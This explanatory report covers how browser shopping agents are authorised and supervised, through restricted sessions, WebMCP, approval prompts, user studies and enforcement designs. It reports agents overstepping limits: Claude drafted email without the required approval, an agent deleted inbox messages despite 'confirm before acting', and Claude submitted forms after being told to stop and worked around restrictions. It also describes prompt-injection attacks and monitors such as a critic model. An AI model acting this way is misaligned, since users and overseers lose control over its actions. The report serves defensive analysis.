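The user can sometimes reduce an agent's powers with existing tools. They could run the agent in a browser profile that is signed in only to the shop, or open a second account there with no stored card. The second account won't contain the user's old orders, though, so an agent using it couldn't check on last week's parcel. Many business services let an administrator create another user who can prepare orders but not submit them, but consumer shops more often have only one kind of account, which can do everything.

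A website could solve this by giving the agent its own restricted session in the user's existing account. Kim and Kim (2026) built a prototype of this, described in *Access Controlled Website Interaction for Agentic AI with Delegated Critical Tasks*. The user places each agent in a high, medium or low trust group and chooses which data each may read. A low-trust agent might see an email address but not a phone number.

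A separate service, called Auth, issues the credentials. The user asks Auth for access for an agent at a certain trust level, and Auth creates a secret session key but gives the user only the key's ID. The user passes the ID to the agent, which exchanges it for the key. Auth checks that the agent belongs to the right group and hands the key over only once. When the agent logs in, the website shows a random 32-digit number, and the agent calculates

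proof = HMAC(session key, random number)

HMAC is a function that combines a secret key with a message to make a code that only a holder of the key can produce. The website gets the same key from Auth, repeats the calculation and compares the results. It can then identify the agent's trust group and the session's time limit, which in the example settings is two hours for high trust, one hour for medium and five minutes for low. When the time runs out, the website logs the agent out.

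Kim and Kim tested the system with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b model, running five trials for each condition and trust level. Every agent with a valid key logged in, and every attempt with a wrong key failed. The website blocked all requests for data outside an agent's permissions, and Auth refused every repeated or unauthorized request for a key. Access took 127 to 140 seconds on average. Even the refused requests took 99 seconds, so most of the delay probably came from the language model.

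All the software ran on one local system, so these times exclude network delays. Kim and Kim's formula gives 13 trips across a network for an agent that fetches three pieces of data. At 50 milliseconds each, these trips would add only about 0.65 seconds.

The tests show that the access rules work as designed, but five trials on a purpose-built website cannot show how well they would resist an attacker. The purchase was also simulated, with the agent retrieving the user's address, phone number and card details from the website and entering them in a form. An agent sent only to search for shirts could have been denied access to the card, which would have prevented it from buying. But an agent trusted with the card would see details that an ordinary checkout with a stored card can keep hidden, and the paper describes no limit on price or item. The restrictions also depend on the agent using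 its own login, because it could bypass them with the user's normal cookie.

### Websites that declare their actions

WebMCP is a proposal from Google and Microsoft that would let websites give agents a list of actions, called tools, so that agents don't have to find the right buttons. A shop's page might register one tool for searching the catalogue and another for checkout, each with a plain-language description and a definition of the inputs it accepts. The agent picks a tool and fills in the inputs, and the page's own code carries out the action. Developers can write tools in JavaScript or add labels to an existing form.

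The main attraction of these tools is efficiency. Without them, an agent reads the page, decides what to click, waits and reads again. In the TAG's review, Idan Levin reported that in a benchmark by Levin's company, agents that worked through the page structure used about five to ten times as many tokens (the units of text a model processes) and took four to five times as long as agents using WebMCP.

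WebMCP changes authorization less than its name suggests. An MCP server can require an OAuth token with its own scopes, but a WebMCP tool runs inside the page the user has open. If the user is signed in, a checkout tool normally has the same session and permissions as the checkout button. Developers can choose to request a confirmation dialog for sensitive actions such as purchases (Google, 2026). An agent can also go back to clicking when a tool is restricted, so Levin's argument that a dedicated interface gives websites one clear place to control and monitor agents holds only if agents have no other way to use the site.

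TAG members noticed these gaps. In September, Marcos Cáceres said the proposal still lacked a permission layer and that its developers knew this. Farolino argues that agents can mix up data or type private details into the wrong site with or without WebMCP, so most of the protection has to come from outside WebMCP. This is reasonable, but it leaves a retailer with no new way to limit an agent.

*Improvements to Web for AI Should Benefit All Users* (Grigsby, 2026) reports that Apple's Safari team formally opposed WebMCP in June. The team would rather improve the labels in ordinary web pages, which would also help people who use screen readers. According to a passage quoted in *Agents and closing gaps with existing semantics* (Hidde), the team also objects that nothing guarantees a tool does what its description states. For example, a tool labelled "check price" could place an order. A misleading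 button can do that too, but a user watching the page might notice it.

WebMCP remains experimental. The Web Machine Learning Community Group's *WebMCP* states that the draft is not a W3C standard or on track to become one. Developers can test it on live sites in Chrome versions 149 to 156, and Google's *Intent to Experiment* estimates a release in version 157. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, was discussing changes with WebMCP's developers in October. On October 26, the TAG said it had not finished its review and listed concerns they should address before release. One was that users might not know which tools a page offers unless they ask the agent.

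### Why a shop might not bother

Browser agents can order from a shop that has done nothing to support them, because they use the pages it built for people. Agents handle 0.4% of online transactions, so a special interface may bring in few extra sales, and it may take considerable work. Google warns that complex sites will probably need restructuring or additional code for WebMCP, and a restricted agent login would require changes to accounts and checkout. Even banks, whose customers have wanted to share data for years, complain about the cost of maintaining secure interfaces.

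Some shops would also lose money if agents skipped their pages, because they earn from advertisements and product suggestions that shoppers see before checkout. Others may not want agents, and whether they may legally refuse them is a separate question. A retailer also has less reason to pay for software that prevents an agent's mistakes if its terms make the customer responsible for them, as Target's do.

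A shop also can't easily find out whether its investment has worked. Yoav Weiss, who is deploying WebMCP to Shopify storefronts, told a W3C meeting in August that developers want to know which agents their customers use and whether those customers achieved what they were trying to do. He doubted that browsers could provide this information in enough detail (minutes of W3C's *WebML CG Teleconference*, 2026).

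Shopify can spread the cost of building tools for agents because it runs the software for many shops. Its WebMCP tools already let agents search catalogues, look up store policies and manage orders, and a small merchant on the platform may not have to write any of them. Faster shopping is enough to justify building these tools commercially. But letting a customer allow an agent to track an order and not place one would take more work, and the shop would have to expect some benefit from a restriction that prevents the agent from making sales.

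## Which actions should the user approve, and does approval show what they meant?

If a shop has little reason to restrict what an agent may do, the operator has to set the limits. The operator usually uses an approval prompt, which stops the agent before an action until the user allows or refuses it. An agent may take hundreds of steps in a task, and few people will read hundreds of prompts, so the operator has to decide which steps are worth interrupting the user for.

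### Forms of approval

Claude in Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension, lets users approve actions at several levels of detail. In its older side panel, Claude can draft a plan that lists the websites it will visit and describes its approach. Once the user approves the plan, Claude works alone within it. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*, Claude must ask again before it visits a website outside the plan, downloads a file or enters sensitive information into a page.

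The newer panel has no plan. In its manual mode, a prompt before each action lets the user allow either that action or everything on that website. Allowing a website permits much more than it appears to. On the shirt retailer's site, it could cover cancelling last week's order as well as searching for a shirt. Anthropic warns that Claude may take unintended actions across a site with this permission. Downloads, sensitive information and granting authorizations still require separate approval.

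Approval of a single purchase is much narrower. On November 13, 2026, OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Wallet for its Dots agents. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet* reports that when a Dot is ready to pay, the user sees the merchant, the items, the total and the card. Help Net Security's *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number* (2026) says the user approves with Face ID, a fingerprint or a similar check, and the payment network then issues a substitute card number. Like a retyped password, this check shows that the user was present but not that they read the list of items.

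A user could also approve a budget in advance. Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026) reports that Visa and OpenAI announced plans in June 2026 to let users set spending caps, restrict merchants and decide when an agent must ask for approval. The first version of the Wallet did not include these controls, and Hindustan Times describes rules for spending limits, product categories and time periods as a later addition.

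The operator can have the user take over the browser to type passwords and card numbers. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent worked this way in July 2025, and Futurism's *OpenAI's New AI Agent Takes One Hour to Order Food* calls the feature "takeover mode". OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* also describes a "watch mode", in which the user had to supervise the agent on certain sites. OpenAI has since replaced some of the typing with approval. If the user agrees, a Dot can fill in a login from the user's 1Password vault or ChatGPT's own password manager, according to OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*. Users still change passwords themselves, Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just launched Dots* reports.

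The operator can also forbid an action even if the user wants it. OpenAI and Anthropic differ most in what they forbid, because Claude in Chrome is not allowed to buy anything.

| Action | ChatGPT and Dots | Claude in Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Buying something | The user approves each Wallet purchase | Prohibited |
| Permanently deleting a file or message | May need approval, depending on the settings | Prohibited |
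| Entering a saved password | A Dot needs the user's approval | Needs explicit permission, as sensitive information |
| Looking for useful work in the background | Connected apps are read-only | No separate rule |
| Routine steps | Built-in rules, which users can add to | Depends on the mode; the newer panel starts with automatic review |

In automatic review, a model checks each action for danger and interrupts the user only for actions it flags as needing approval. Users who want no checks can choose "Skip all approvals", but the prohibitions still apply.

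xAI advises users of its agent, Grok Bot, to put limits in the request itself. In a sample request in xAI's *Approvals, security, and privacy*, the user tells the agent to draft a change to an advertising budget but not to make it, and to ask for approval after showing the current value, the proposed value and the expected impact. This is good advice, but a sentence in a request doesn't guarantee that the agent will stop. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, recounts how a safety researcher told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting", and the agent began deleting messages from the researcher's real inbox anyway.

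Settings also don't always work as labeled. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tried five agents from OpenAI and Anthropic in May and June 2026. The Claude chatbot created an email draft without asking, even though the tool was set to "Needs approval", and its request to the tool was marked as not requiring approval. When they asked why, Claude replied that it had inferred permission from their prompt. The only way they found to stop this behavior was to remove access to the tool.

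They also found that ChatGPT's agent mode, which used a remote browser, opened Gmail without asking permission, although the same action needed permission outside that browser. OpenAI had promised in *Introducing ChatGPT agent* that the agent would ask for permission before "actions of consequence". OpenAI may not have counted reading email as consequential, but a user with confidential messages might. Both companies have changed their products since these tests.

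### When an agent should ask

OpenAI intends ChatGPT's cloud browser to ask before an action that may be hard to undo or that creates a financial, legal or account commitment. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* adds actions that affect another service or expose sensitive information. xAI's list includes publishing, accepting legal terms and changing permissions. Most of these entries concern whether the user can reverse the action, what it costs, whether it reveals private data or whether it affects other people. An action's novelty is another reason to ask, and asking about novel actions would have caught some of the mistakes described earlier.

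Whether an action can be reversed depends on the details. Moving a file to the trash and emptying the trash are both deletions, but only the second is final. A shirt order is reversible if the shop accepts returns, although the user may have to pay postage. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, recommends that prompts show whether the user can recover from an action, instead of presenting every action of the same type as equally risky.

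Cost is easy to measure, but a price threshold misses actions that involve no spending, such as when Muse gave a stranger Matt Robb's address. An agent could also make twenty $9 purchases without reaching a $10 threshold, so the operator should count total spending as well as the price of each purchase.

An agent should ask for approval before it types private data into an unfamiliar site, because a web page can read what someone types before they submit the form. If the agent fills in the user's name, phone number and address at an unfamiliar shop and asks for approval only at the final payment, the shop may already have the data.

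Effects on other people are easy to overlook because the approval prompt goes to the user. If an agent accepts an offer for a keyboard the user is selling, the buyer may travel across the city to collect it. If the user then cancels, the buyer has wasted an evening, even though the user loses nothing.

Requiring approval for any action the agent hasn't taken before can catch some errors that nobody thought to list. In the printer toner example, a prompt on the first purchase from any new seller would have given the user a chance to object. This rule is less useful in the first week, when nearly everything the agent does is new.

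The criteria might lead to the following choices for a shopping agent.

| Action | Ask first? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Compare shirt prices on public pages | No | There is nothing to undo and no private data |
| Put a $28 shirt in the cart | No | The user can easily remove it |
| Reorder the usual socks for $12 | Not if the user has approved a rule for it | The seller, item and price are familiar |
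| Buy $12 socks from a new shop | Yes | A new company gets the user's address |
| Accept an offer and send a home address | Yes | The buyer can't forget the address |
| Cancel a flight with no refund | Yes | The loss is permanent |

Even with a good approval policy, an agent has to recognize these actions before it can ask about them. Yan had a language model classify tools from their descriptions, by whether they spend money, send messages, delete things and so on. In a simulation where the user had forbidden a category, the classifier failed to stop 14% of the tools in that category and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. Yan deliberately included ambiguous and high-stakes tools, so the error rate on ordinary ones may be lower.

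### When someone else should approve

An approval prompt normally goes to the person using the agent, who may not have the authority to approve the action. For example, an employee with a $1,000 company spending limit can press "allow" on a $5,000 order. The click shows that the employee agreed to the order, but not that the company did.

Employers can set some limits beforehand. OpenAI doesn't offer a permanent "always allow" option for app actions in employer-managed workspaces. OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* explains that administrators choose the available apps and actions and can restrict the values in a request. Actions that change something need human approval by default. Anthropic lets employers list the websites Claude may visit or must avoid. If the company also requires a manager to approve large orders, the operator has to send those approval prompts to the manager.

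Jenkins and colleagues argue that a person in the loop can provide oversight only if they have the power to intervene, an understanding of the situation, the authority to act and a procedure to follow if something goes wrong. An employee who watched the agent compare suppliers may understand the order but lack the authority to approve it. A manager who has that authority may see only the seller and the total, so the manager's approval prompt should include more background than the employee's.

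At home, too, the user's approval may not be enough. One partner may be able to log in to a joint account, but an agent should not close it without the other's agreement. The same applies to cancelling a shared phone contract or publishing photos from a family album. Privacy International's *Do early steps into agentic AI respect our needs for privacy* asks what happens to the data of a user's family or employer when an agent reads a calendar or an inbox. The operator cannot practically get consent from everyone who has ever emailed the user, but it can at least limit what the agent copies elsewhere. When the user is a teenager, OpenAI lets a parent or guardian turn the cloud browser on or off in the teenager's linked account.

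OAuth assumes a single user, so a household or company that needs two people to approve an action may have to arrange this outside the agent, such as with a bank account that requires two signatures.

### What people do when they see a prompt

Research on older prompts is discouraging. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2012 study of Android permissions as evidence that few people noticed or understood the permission screens shown when they installed an app. It also cites a 2010 field experiment in which people accepted consent dialogs that resembled familiar boilerplate. But a 2013 study of browser security warnings found that their effectiveness depended strongly on design.

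Hossain and colleagues then tested four types of agent prompt. They recruited 80 volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each type. Each person approved or refused 12 actions proposed by an agent, for 960 decisions in total. Half of the actions violated a restriction that the scenario's user had set.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe actions approved | Safe actions approved | Median decision time |
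|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's restriction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organized around the action's result | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

More information helped a lot, but even with the best prompt, people approved almost a quarter of the unsafe actions. The benefit of reorganizing the facts is uncertain. The adjusted difference between the last two prompts was a reduction of 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8.

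The participants were also unusually well placed to catch errors, because their only task was to review the agent and half of what they saw was wrong. An ordinary user who has approved fifty harmless actions in a row has much less reason to read the next prompt carefully.

Yan had 113 Americans who don't work in software supervise a simulated agent through a day of email, travel and other everyday tasks. The agent proposed 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the assigned task, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. One group approved or refused each action. In another, a model allowed 8 actions automatically and sent the other 10 to the participant, including all 7 that went beyond the task. A third group set standing rules before the day began.

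People who decided on every action blocked 59.6% of the actions that went beyond the task. Those who saw only the 10 selected prompts blocked 53.9%, and those with standing rules blocked 39.6% (97 of 245). All three groups reported feeling highly in control, and their ratings did not reliably differ, so a user's confidence in their settings is poor evidence that the settings work.

These approvals are difficult to interpret. In the first group, 30 of 34 people let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, although nobody had asked it to. Many may have thought this was a good idea. Only 7 of the 34 let it announce publicly that they were traveling. People can properly consent to something they did not ask for, so going beyond the original task is not always a mistake. But only about three quarters of the outcomes in the first two groups matched the preferences the same people had stated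 about those actions a few minutes earlier. Some may have changed their minds when they saw the context, and others may not have been paying much attention.

In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) studied a harder problem, in which an attacker had manipulated the agent into deceiving its user. Their 303 participants each completed three tasks, such as choosing a job candidate, and then answered a question about whether they had noticed anything unusual. The rate of noticing was 8.6% with a static notice, 20% with a persistent reminder and 25% with an interactive alert. The paper describes these rates as shares of participants, but it also reports that 85 of the 303 participants (28%) noticed an attack, which is higher than all three rates. The rates are therefore probably shares of tasks.

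Participants thought they were more vigilant than they were. Before the tasks, 75.9% said they often checked an AI's output. Technical professionals did slightly worse than other participants under all three types of warning. Some participants who missed the attack trusted the agent more after seeing an alert, because they took the alert as a sign of a well-made system. The study measured whether people noticed deception, not whether they approved an action, so its percentages aren't comparable with Yan's. But it suggests that interrupting users works better than showing a notice on the screen, though interruptions still often fail.

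Some people respond to excessive approval prompts by turning them off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of incidents in which agents worked with files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had enabled automatic approval, sometimes to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompts did not explain the action's effects. (Some reports fall into both groups.) These reports can't show how risky automatic approval is, because they exclude the many sessions in which nothing went wrong.

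*Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep working rather than growing trust. This matters when operators use past approvals to decide when to stop asking. If a user presses "allow" forty times just to dismiss the prompt, the operator may wrongly conclude that they are happy with all forty actions.

### An illustrative calculation

Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, of which 10 are unintended. These figures are invented, as are the noticing rates below. If the agent asks about every action and the user notices 20% of the errors, the prompts catch

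10 × 0.20 = 2 errors

If the agent asks about only 50 actions, 8 of the errors are among those 50, and the user notices 80% of them, the prompts catch

8 × 0.80 = 6.4 errors

The agent asks one-twentieth as often, and the user catches more than three times as many errors. But this depends on two generous assumptions.

The first is that the operator can find most of the errors in advance. In the example, 5% of the actions contain 80% of the errors. If the operator picked 50 actions at random, they would contain half an error on average and the user would catch 0.4, which is worse than asking about everything.

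The second is that people pay much more attention when they see fewer prompts. The selective approach catches more errors as long as the user notices more than 25% of the errors shown, so the increase doesn't have to be as large as in the example. But Yan's results give little support for any increase, since the group with 10 prompts blocked slightly less overreach than the group with 18. The session was short and the difference in the number of prompts was small, so we can't infer from it what would happen with 50 prompts instead of 1,000, but the result is a reason not to assume that attention rises automatically.

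The calculation also treats every error as equally bad. The two errors outside the 50 prompts go ahead without the user seeing them. Adding the wrong socks to a cart hardly matters, but sending a tax return to a stranger may be worse than the other nine errors combined. An attacker who knows which actions trigger a prompt can also try to exploit the ones that don't.

The calculation leaves out the safe actions that people refuse and the time they spend answering prompts. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, people refused 8.3% of safe actions with the short prompt and 14.2% with the most detailed one. At those rates, asking briefly about all 1,000 actions would block about 80 that the user wanted, while asking in detail about 50 would block 6. At the study's median decision times, the 1,000 short prompts would take around four and a half hours and the 50 detailed ones less than half an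 hour. Users would probably switch off a system that asked about every action, which is perhaps the best argument for asking in detail about a few.

### What a good prompt shows

Hossain and colleagues recommend showing the user's original restriction in the user's own words, along with the exact action, its overall effect and the evidence for that effect. A prompt for the shirt order could look like this:

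> **You asked for:** "Find a shirt for less than $30, but don't buy it."
> **Next action:** Order one blue shirt, size M, from Example Shirts
> **Total:** $33.90, including $5.90 for delivery
> **Shared with the shop:** Name, home address and phone number
> **To undo:** Return within 30 days; you pay the postage

The first two lines make the conflict obvious, and the total shows that the delivery charge puts the $28 shirt over the limit. A shorter prompt, such as "Complete your shirt order?", would leave the user to remember what they had asked for an hour earlier.

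It is most convenient to have the agent write the approval prompt, but the agent may misdescribe the action. An agent that has misunderstood its task is likely to repeat the misunderstanding in its summary. If it wrongly thinks the user asked it to order a shirt, it may describe the purchase as the final step of the request. An agent influenced by a prompt injection might describe a harmful action as harmless. In one example from Hossain and colleagues, the user allows an agent to send an auditor only summary totals, but text hidden in a vendor's note leads the agent to copy raw invoice data into the file. "Send report.csv to the auditor" accurately describes the next step but doesn't mention the raw data, which is the user's reason to refuse.

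Hossain and colleagues therefore have separate software record the agent's actual requests and build the prompt from that record. It also tracks which files the agent used to make the attachment. If a detail changes after the user approves, the software checks again. This precaution is necessary because other research they cite has found that the action a user approves can differ from the one the agent carries out.

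The user may not be able to tell from an exact record what an action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* gives the example of a prompt to approve the command `python3 setup.py`. The prompt shows the exact command, but the command can carry out any instructions hidden in the file. Similarly, the operator's software may record a click on a button labeled "Continue", which opens the next page on one site and places the order on another. The operator has to interpret the page to describe the click's effect, and may get it wrong. A structured checkout that supplies the item and price separately would make an accurate prompt much easier to write.

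Longer chains of events are also hard to explain in a sentence. When a violation depended on several earlier steps, participants in Hossain and colleagues' study approved 7 of 30 unsafe actions whether they saw the full log or the organized version. The sample is small, but the result is a reason to let users inspect how the agent reached the proposed action.

The prompt should also make clear what "no" means. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents try to find another way after a user denies a permission request. If the user refused to buy a shirt only because the shop was unfamiliar, trying another shop is useful. If they didn't want a shirt at all, the refusal should apply to every shop. Separate buttons for "not this shop" and "don't buy anything" would record the difference.

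Even a perfect approval prompt can only establish that the user agreed to what it shows. A user who approves the purchase of a blue shirt in size M may have assumed the agent had checked the sleeve length.

### Fewer prompts and consent in advance

The evidence on fatigue is a good reason to ask users less often and let them set rules instead. A user can decide once that an agent may reorder the same socks, and the rule will still apply when they aren't there to answer. They can also think about the limit when they aren't rushing to finish a task. Operators are already moving in this direction. Anthropic made automatic review the default in its newer side panel, according to its *Use Claude in Chrome Safely*, and OpenAI has reduced repeat requests from Dots.

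The objection to broad advance consent is that people can't foresee what a capable agent will do, so their consent may not mean much. South points to a conflict between preemptive authorization and least privilege, the principle that a program should have only the access it needs. An agent that might handle many different tasks needs broad permission, but each task requires only a small part of it. Robb's "always allow" was this kind of broad consent.

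Yan's participants seem to have recognized the difficulty. They wrote 140 rules about spending, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private data, and chose "ask" instead of "allow" or "never" for 114 of them. The rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9 but left most of the important decisions for later. When the prompts appeared, participants approved 133 of the 199 actions that went beyond the task (66.8%). People who decided on every action approved 40.3% of such actions.

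It isn't clear why the people with rules were more permissive. Perhaps they felt that writing the rules had already protected them. Part of the gap arises because participants who chose "never" for private data did not get a prompt about it, which left a more willing group to answer. But this can't explain the whole result, since the rules group blocked less overreach overall, even counting what their "never" rules stopped. Yan also added participants to that group after the initial random assignment, so the comparison is somewhat weaker than in a fully randomized trial.

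The study is good evidence that four broad categories can't replace careful decisions, but it is less informative about narrow rules. "Spend money: allow" could cover a sandwich or a sofa, while "one pair of the same socks each month from this shop, for no more than $12 including delivery" leaves very little to interpret. Consent in advance is most convincing when the user already knows what they are agreeing to, for example from having approved the same purchase several times. The rule should also have an end date, since the user may not want the same thing a few years later.

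Michael and Roesner found that the commercial agents they tested often made users choose between frequent prompts and review by a model, which users could hardly see or control. Narrow rules would be better for routine purchases, with prompts for new sellers, larger amounts and anything the user can't undo. Automated checks could then handle more of the remaining decisions, although they can make mistakes too.

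"Never" rules are underused. Yan's participants wrote only 16, but these blocked 31 actions without taking up anyone's attention. They are also less vague than advance permission, because a user can forbid all purchases without foreseeing each one an agent might make.

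## How can the operator check an action against the user's instruction?

A rule such as "never buy anything" only helps if software stops the agent before it presses "place order". Only the operator has both the user's instruction and the agent's next action in time to do this. By comparing the two, the operator can prevent a mistake that the retailer and the card company could only help fix afterwards.

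### How the operator can misjudge an action

The instruction may be unclear. "Find a shirt for less than $30" doesn't specify whether the price includes delivery. South gives the example of a user who forwards a complex email thread with an instruction. If the instruction is "please sort this out", the agent has to decide which requests in the thread the user wants it to carry out.

A model can also fail to follow a clear instruction. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) includes cases in which Claude submitted sensitive forms on real websites. In one evaluation, Claude Haiku 4.5 was told to stop before the final submission but submitted the form several times because it expected another confirmation page, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. A shopping agent could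 make the same mistake at any shop where the "continue" button places the order.

In a prompt injection, someone other than the user puts instructions in the content an agent reads. A language model receives the user's request and the contents of a web page both as text, and it has no fully reliable way to tell which words have the user's authority. A sentence in a product review or an email can therefore redirect the agent. This is a problem of consent as well as security, because the agent treats a stranger's instructions as if the user had agreed to them, when the user only agreed to let it read the page.

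### The confused deputy

A "confused deputy" is a program that misuses its legitimate authority on someone else's behalf. Norm Hardy described the original case in 1988. A company's compiler, a program that turns source code into runnable software, had permission to write to a system directory that also held the company's billing file. Users couldn't change that file themselves, but they could choose where the compiler saved its debugging output, and one user gave the name of the billing file. The compiler overwrote the bills, using permission the company had granted it to record usage statistics.

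A browser agent can end up in the same position. The author of a web page can't open the user's inbox, but the agent may be able to. If text on the page leads the agent to forward a private message, the email service receives an ordinary request from a signed-in account.

One remedy is to give the agent less authority. Ibrahim and Li treat prompt injection mainly as a problem of agents with more privileges than their current task needs. They argue that written warnings to the model can't reliably prevent it once the agent has powerful tools, so fixed software should enforce the limits. The other remedy is to track whose request each action serves. A request from a web page would then carry only the page author's authority, which doesn't extend to the user's inbox. This is harder to build, but some tasks need it. An agent that answers email must both read messages from strangers and send replies,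 so the operator can't remove either power.

### Turning a request into enforceable limits

South and colleagues propose translating the user's request into rules that ordinary software can enforce. They distinguish task scoping, which specifies what an agent may do, from resource scoping, which specifies the files, websites and tools it may use. They recommend starting with resources, because a program can check a folder or web address against a list without interpreting anything. A model tricked by an attacker still can't open a folder that the rules exclude.

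In one example, a user writes that the agent may read and change the directories for "projectAlpha" but may not open the financial folders. A language model turns this into a formal policy that names the permitted and forbidden folders, which the user reviews and corrects if necessary. If the agent later needs something the policy doesn't cover, the software can ask the user.

The translation is the weak point. If the model overlooks a financial folder with an unhelpful name, the user has to spot the omission in a list they may only skim. South and colleagues leave testing such translations to future work. They also acknowledge that policies can become very long on the web, where an agent can do an enormous number of things. A list of permitted websites is much less precise than a list of folders, since a shop's search page and checkout are usually on the same site.

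### A policy for the shirt

The request to find a shirt might produce this policy:

```
request:    "Find a shirt for less than $30, but don't buy it."
allow:      read public pages at Example Shirts and two other shops
            use search boxes, filters and size menus
            put items in a cart
forbid:     sign in, or use cookies from earlier visits
            enter a name, address, phone number, email or card
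            place an order or start a trial
            submit any other form
otherwise:  ask the user
ends:       when the agent reports its results
```

| The agent tries to | Result |
|---|---|
| Filter the shirts by price | Allowed |
| Press "Place order" | Blocked, if the software recognizes the button |
| Sign in to see a members' price | Blocked, though the user might have wanted the discount |
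| Enter an address to get a delivery quote | Blocked |
| Open a fourth shop | The user decides |
| Recommend a $28 shirt with $5.90 delivery | Allowed, because the policy doesn't say whether the limit includes delivery |
| Recommend a poor shirt because of misleading text on the page | Allowed |

The ban on ordering is the most important rule and the hardest to enforce, because the software has to work out what each button does. The operator can rely less on that by starting the task in a browser with no cookies and withholding the user's card and address, so that the agent can't complete a purchase even if it presses the wrong button. In the original case, the agent had access to an account it could buy from, so preventing an order depended on the model following the words "don't buy it".

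The operator can also filter the agent's web requests. Browsers normally use a GET request to fetch a page and a POST request to submit a form or an order, and under web standards a GET request should not change anything. An agent limited to GET requests could read most catalogues but would find it hard to buy a shirt. Some shops use POST for ordinary searches, though, and some let a GET request change a cart, so the operator would need exceptions.

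The last two rows of the table matter less. A bad recommendation wastes the user's time, but the user can still decline to buy the shirt.

### Separating the user's words from the page

A policy limits what a misled agent can do. Developers also try to stop pages from misleading the agent. The simplest method is to mark page text as untrusted and train the model not to follow instructions in it. This reduces successful attacks but doesn't guarantee that every attack will fail, because the same model still reads both the user's words and the page.

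A stricter design uses two models. One sees only the user's request and writes a plan. The other reads the pages but has no tools, and it returns only the information the plan needs, such as a price. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) presents a system of this kind, called CaMeL. CaMeL also records where each piece of information came from and checks this before using it in an action. A policy could therefore stop the agent from sending a private file to an email address it found on a web page.

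CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks such as handling email, banking and travel bookings, with provable security, compared with 84% for an agent without the defence. That is a modest loss for a strong guarantee, but the tasks use tools with defined inputs. A browser agent often can't plan its clicks until it has seen the page, so the planning model needs information about the page, which an attacker may be able to influence. CaMeL also can't check whether a price on the page is true.

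### Limiting the websites in a task

Google published the security design of Chrome's agent in December 2025. For each task, Chrome keeps one list of sites that the agent may read and another of sites where it may also click and type. If the agent tries to add a site, a separate component checks whether the site is relevant to the task. This component doesn't see untrusted page content, so text on a page can't directly cause it to add a site.

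For the shirt purchase, the lists might contain three shops but not the user's bank or inbox. A malicious product page then couldn't use the agent to read the user's email. But if the agent is allowed to click on the shops' sites, the lists wouldn't stop it from placing an unwanted order there. The lists are also less useful when hostile text and private data are on the same site, as in an inbox.

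### A second model that reviews each action

Chrome's design also includes a model called the User Alignment Critic. After the agent chooses an action and before it acts, the critic checks whether the action serves the user's stated goal. The critic receives a description of the action but not the raw page, which again keeps an attacker's text away from it. If the critic rejects the action, the agent receives feedback and can try something else. After repeated failures, the agent can return control to the user.

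"Place an order at Example Shirts" plainly conflicts with "don't buy it", so the critic should reject it. "Click Continue" is harder to judge, because the isolation that protects the critic from manipulation also prevents it from seeing the page that would show what the button does.

A fairly accurate critic would still raise many false alarms, because most actions are harmless. Suppose a critic had the same error rates as Yan's tool classifier (14% missed, 4% wrongly stopped) and reviewed 1,000 actions, 10 of them unintended. It would stop

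10 × 0.86 = 8.6 unintended actions

990 × 0.04 = 39.6 harmless actions

More than four in five of its interventions would be unnecessary. If each one led to an approval prompt, the user would have another reason to stop reading the prompts.

Sending the agent back to try again avoids the prompt, but the agent may respond to the rejection by looking for a way past the critic. Anthropic attributes most of the behavior in its October report to "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task, according to Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a firmer response for its own testing. When a classifier detects that a model is trying to escape a test environment or has unexpectedly obtained internet access, it blocks the action,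 ends the task and alerts a person. Ending the task makes sense in those cases, but users would not tolerate it every time a critic misjudged a purchase.

### Test results

Much of the published testing concerns prompt injection. In August 2025, Anthropic reported results for its Chrome extension on 123 test cases covering 29 attack scenarios. The attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without safeguards and 11.2% with them. In November, the company reported a success rate of about 1% for a newer model with better safeguards, against an automated attacker that tried and combined several techniques. The lower rate is encouraging, though the tests differed too much to measure the improvement precisely. A low success rate can still be enough for an attacker who can place text on thousands of pages.

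More recently, Anthropic responded to its October findings by updating its web-access tools to detect and block unsafe behavior. In testing, the updated tools blocked every case it had reported, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic restricts Claude AI internet access after bypassing safeguards*. This is a useful check that the tools fix known failures, but it is weak evidence about new ones. A stronger test would mix unfamiliar failures with harmless actions to measure what the tools miss and what they wrongly block.

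An agent that resists most attacks may still misunderstand its user. Models often failed Visa's shopping scenarios, in which the customer left some requirements unsaid. Operators may have more trouble with ordinary misunderstandings than with attackers.

### Actions that no user requested

An operator can check an action against the user's instruction only if there is a user. In several incidents in 2026, agents acted on real websites during their developers' own tests. The developer was also the operator, and no customer had given an instruction.

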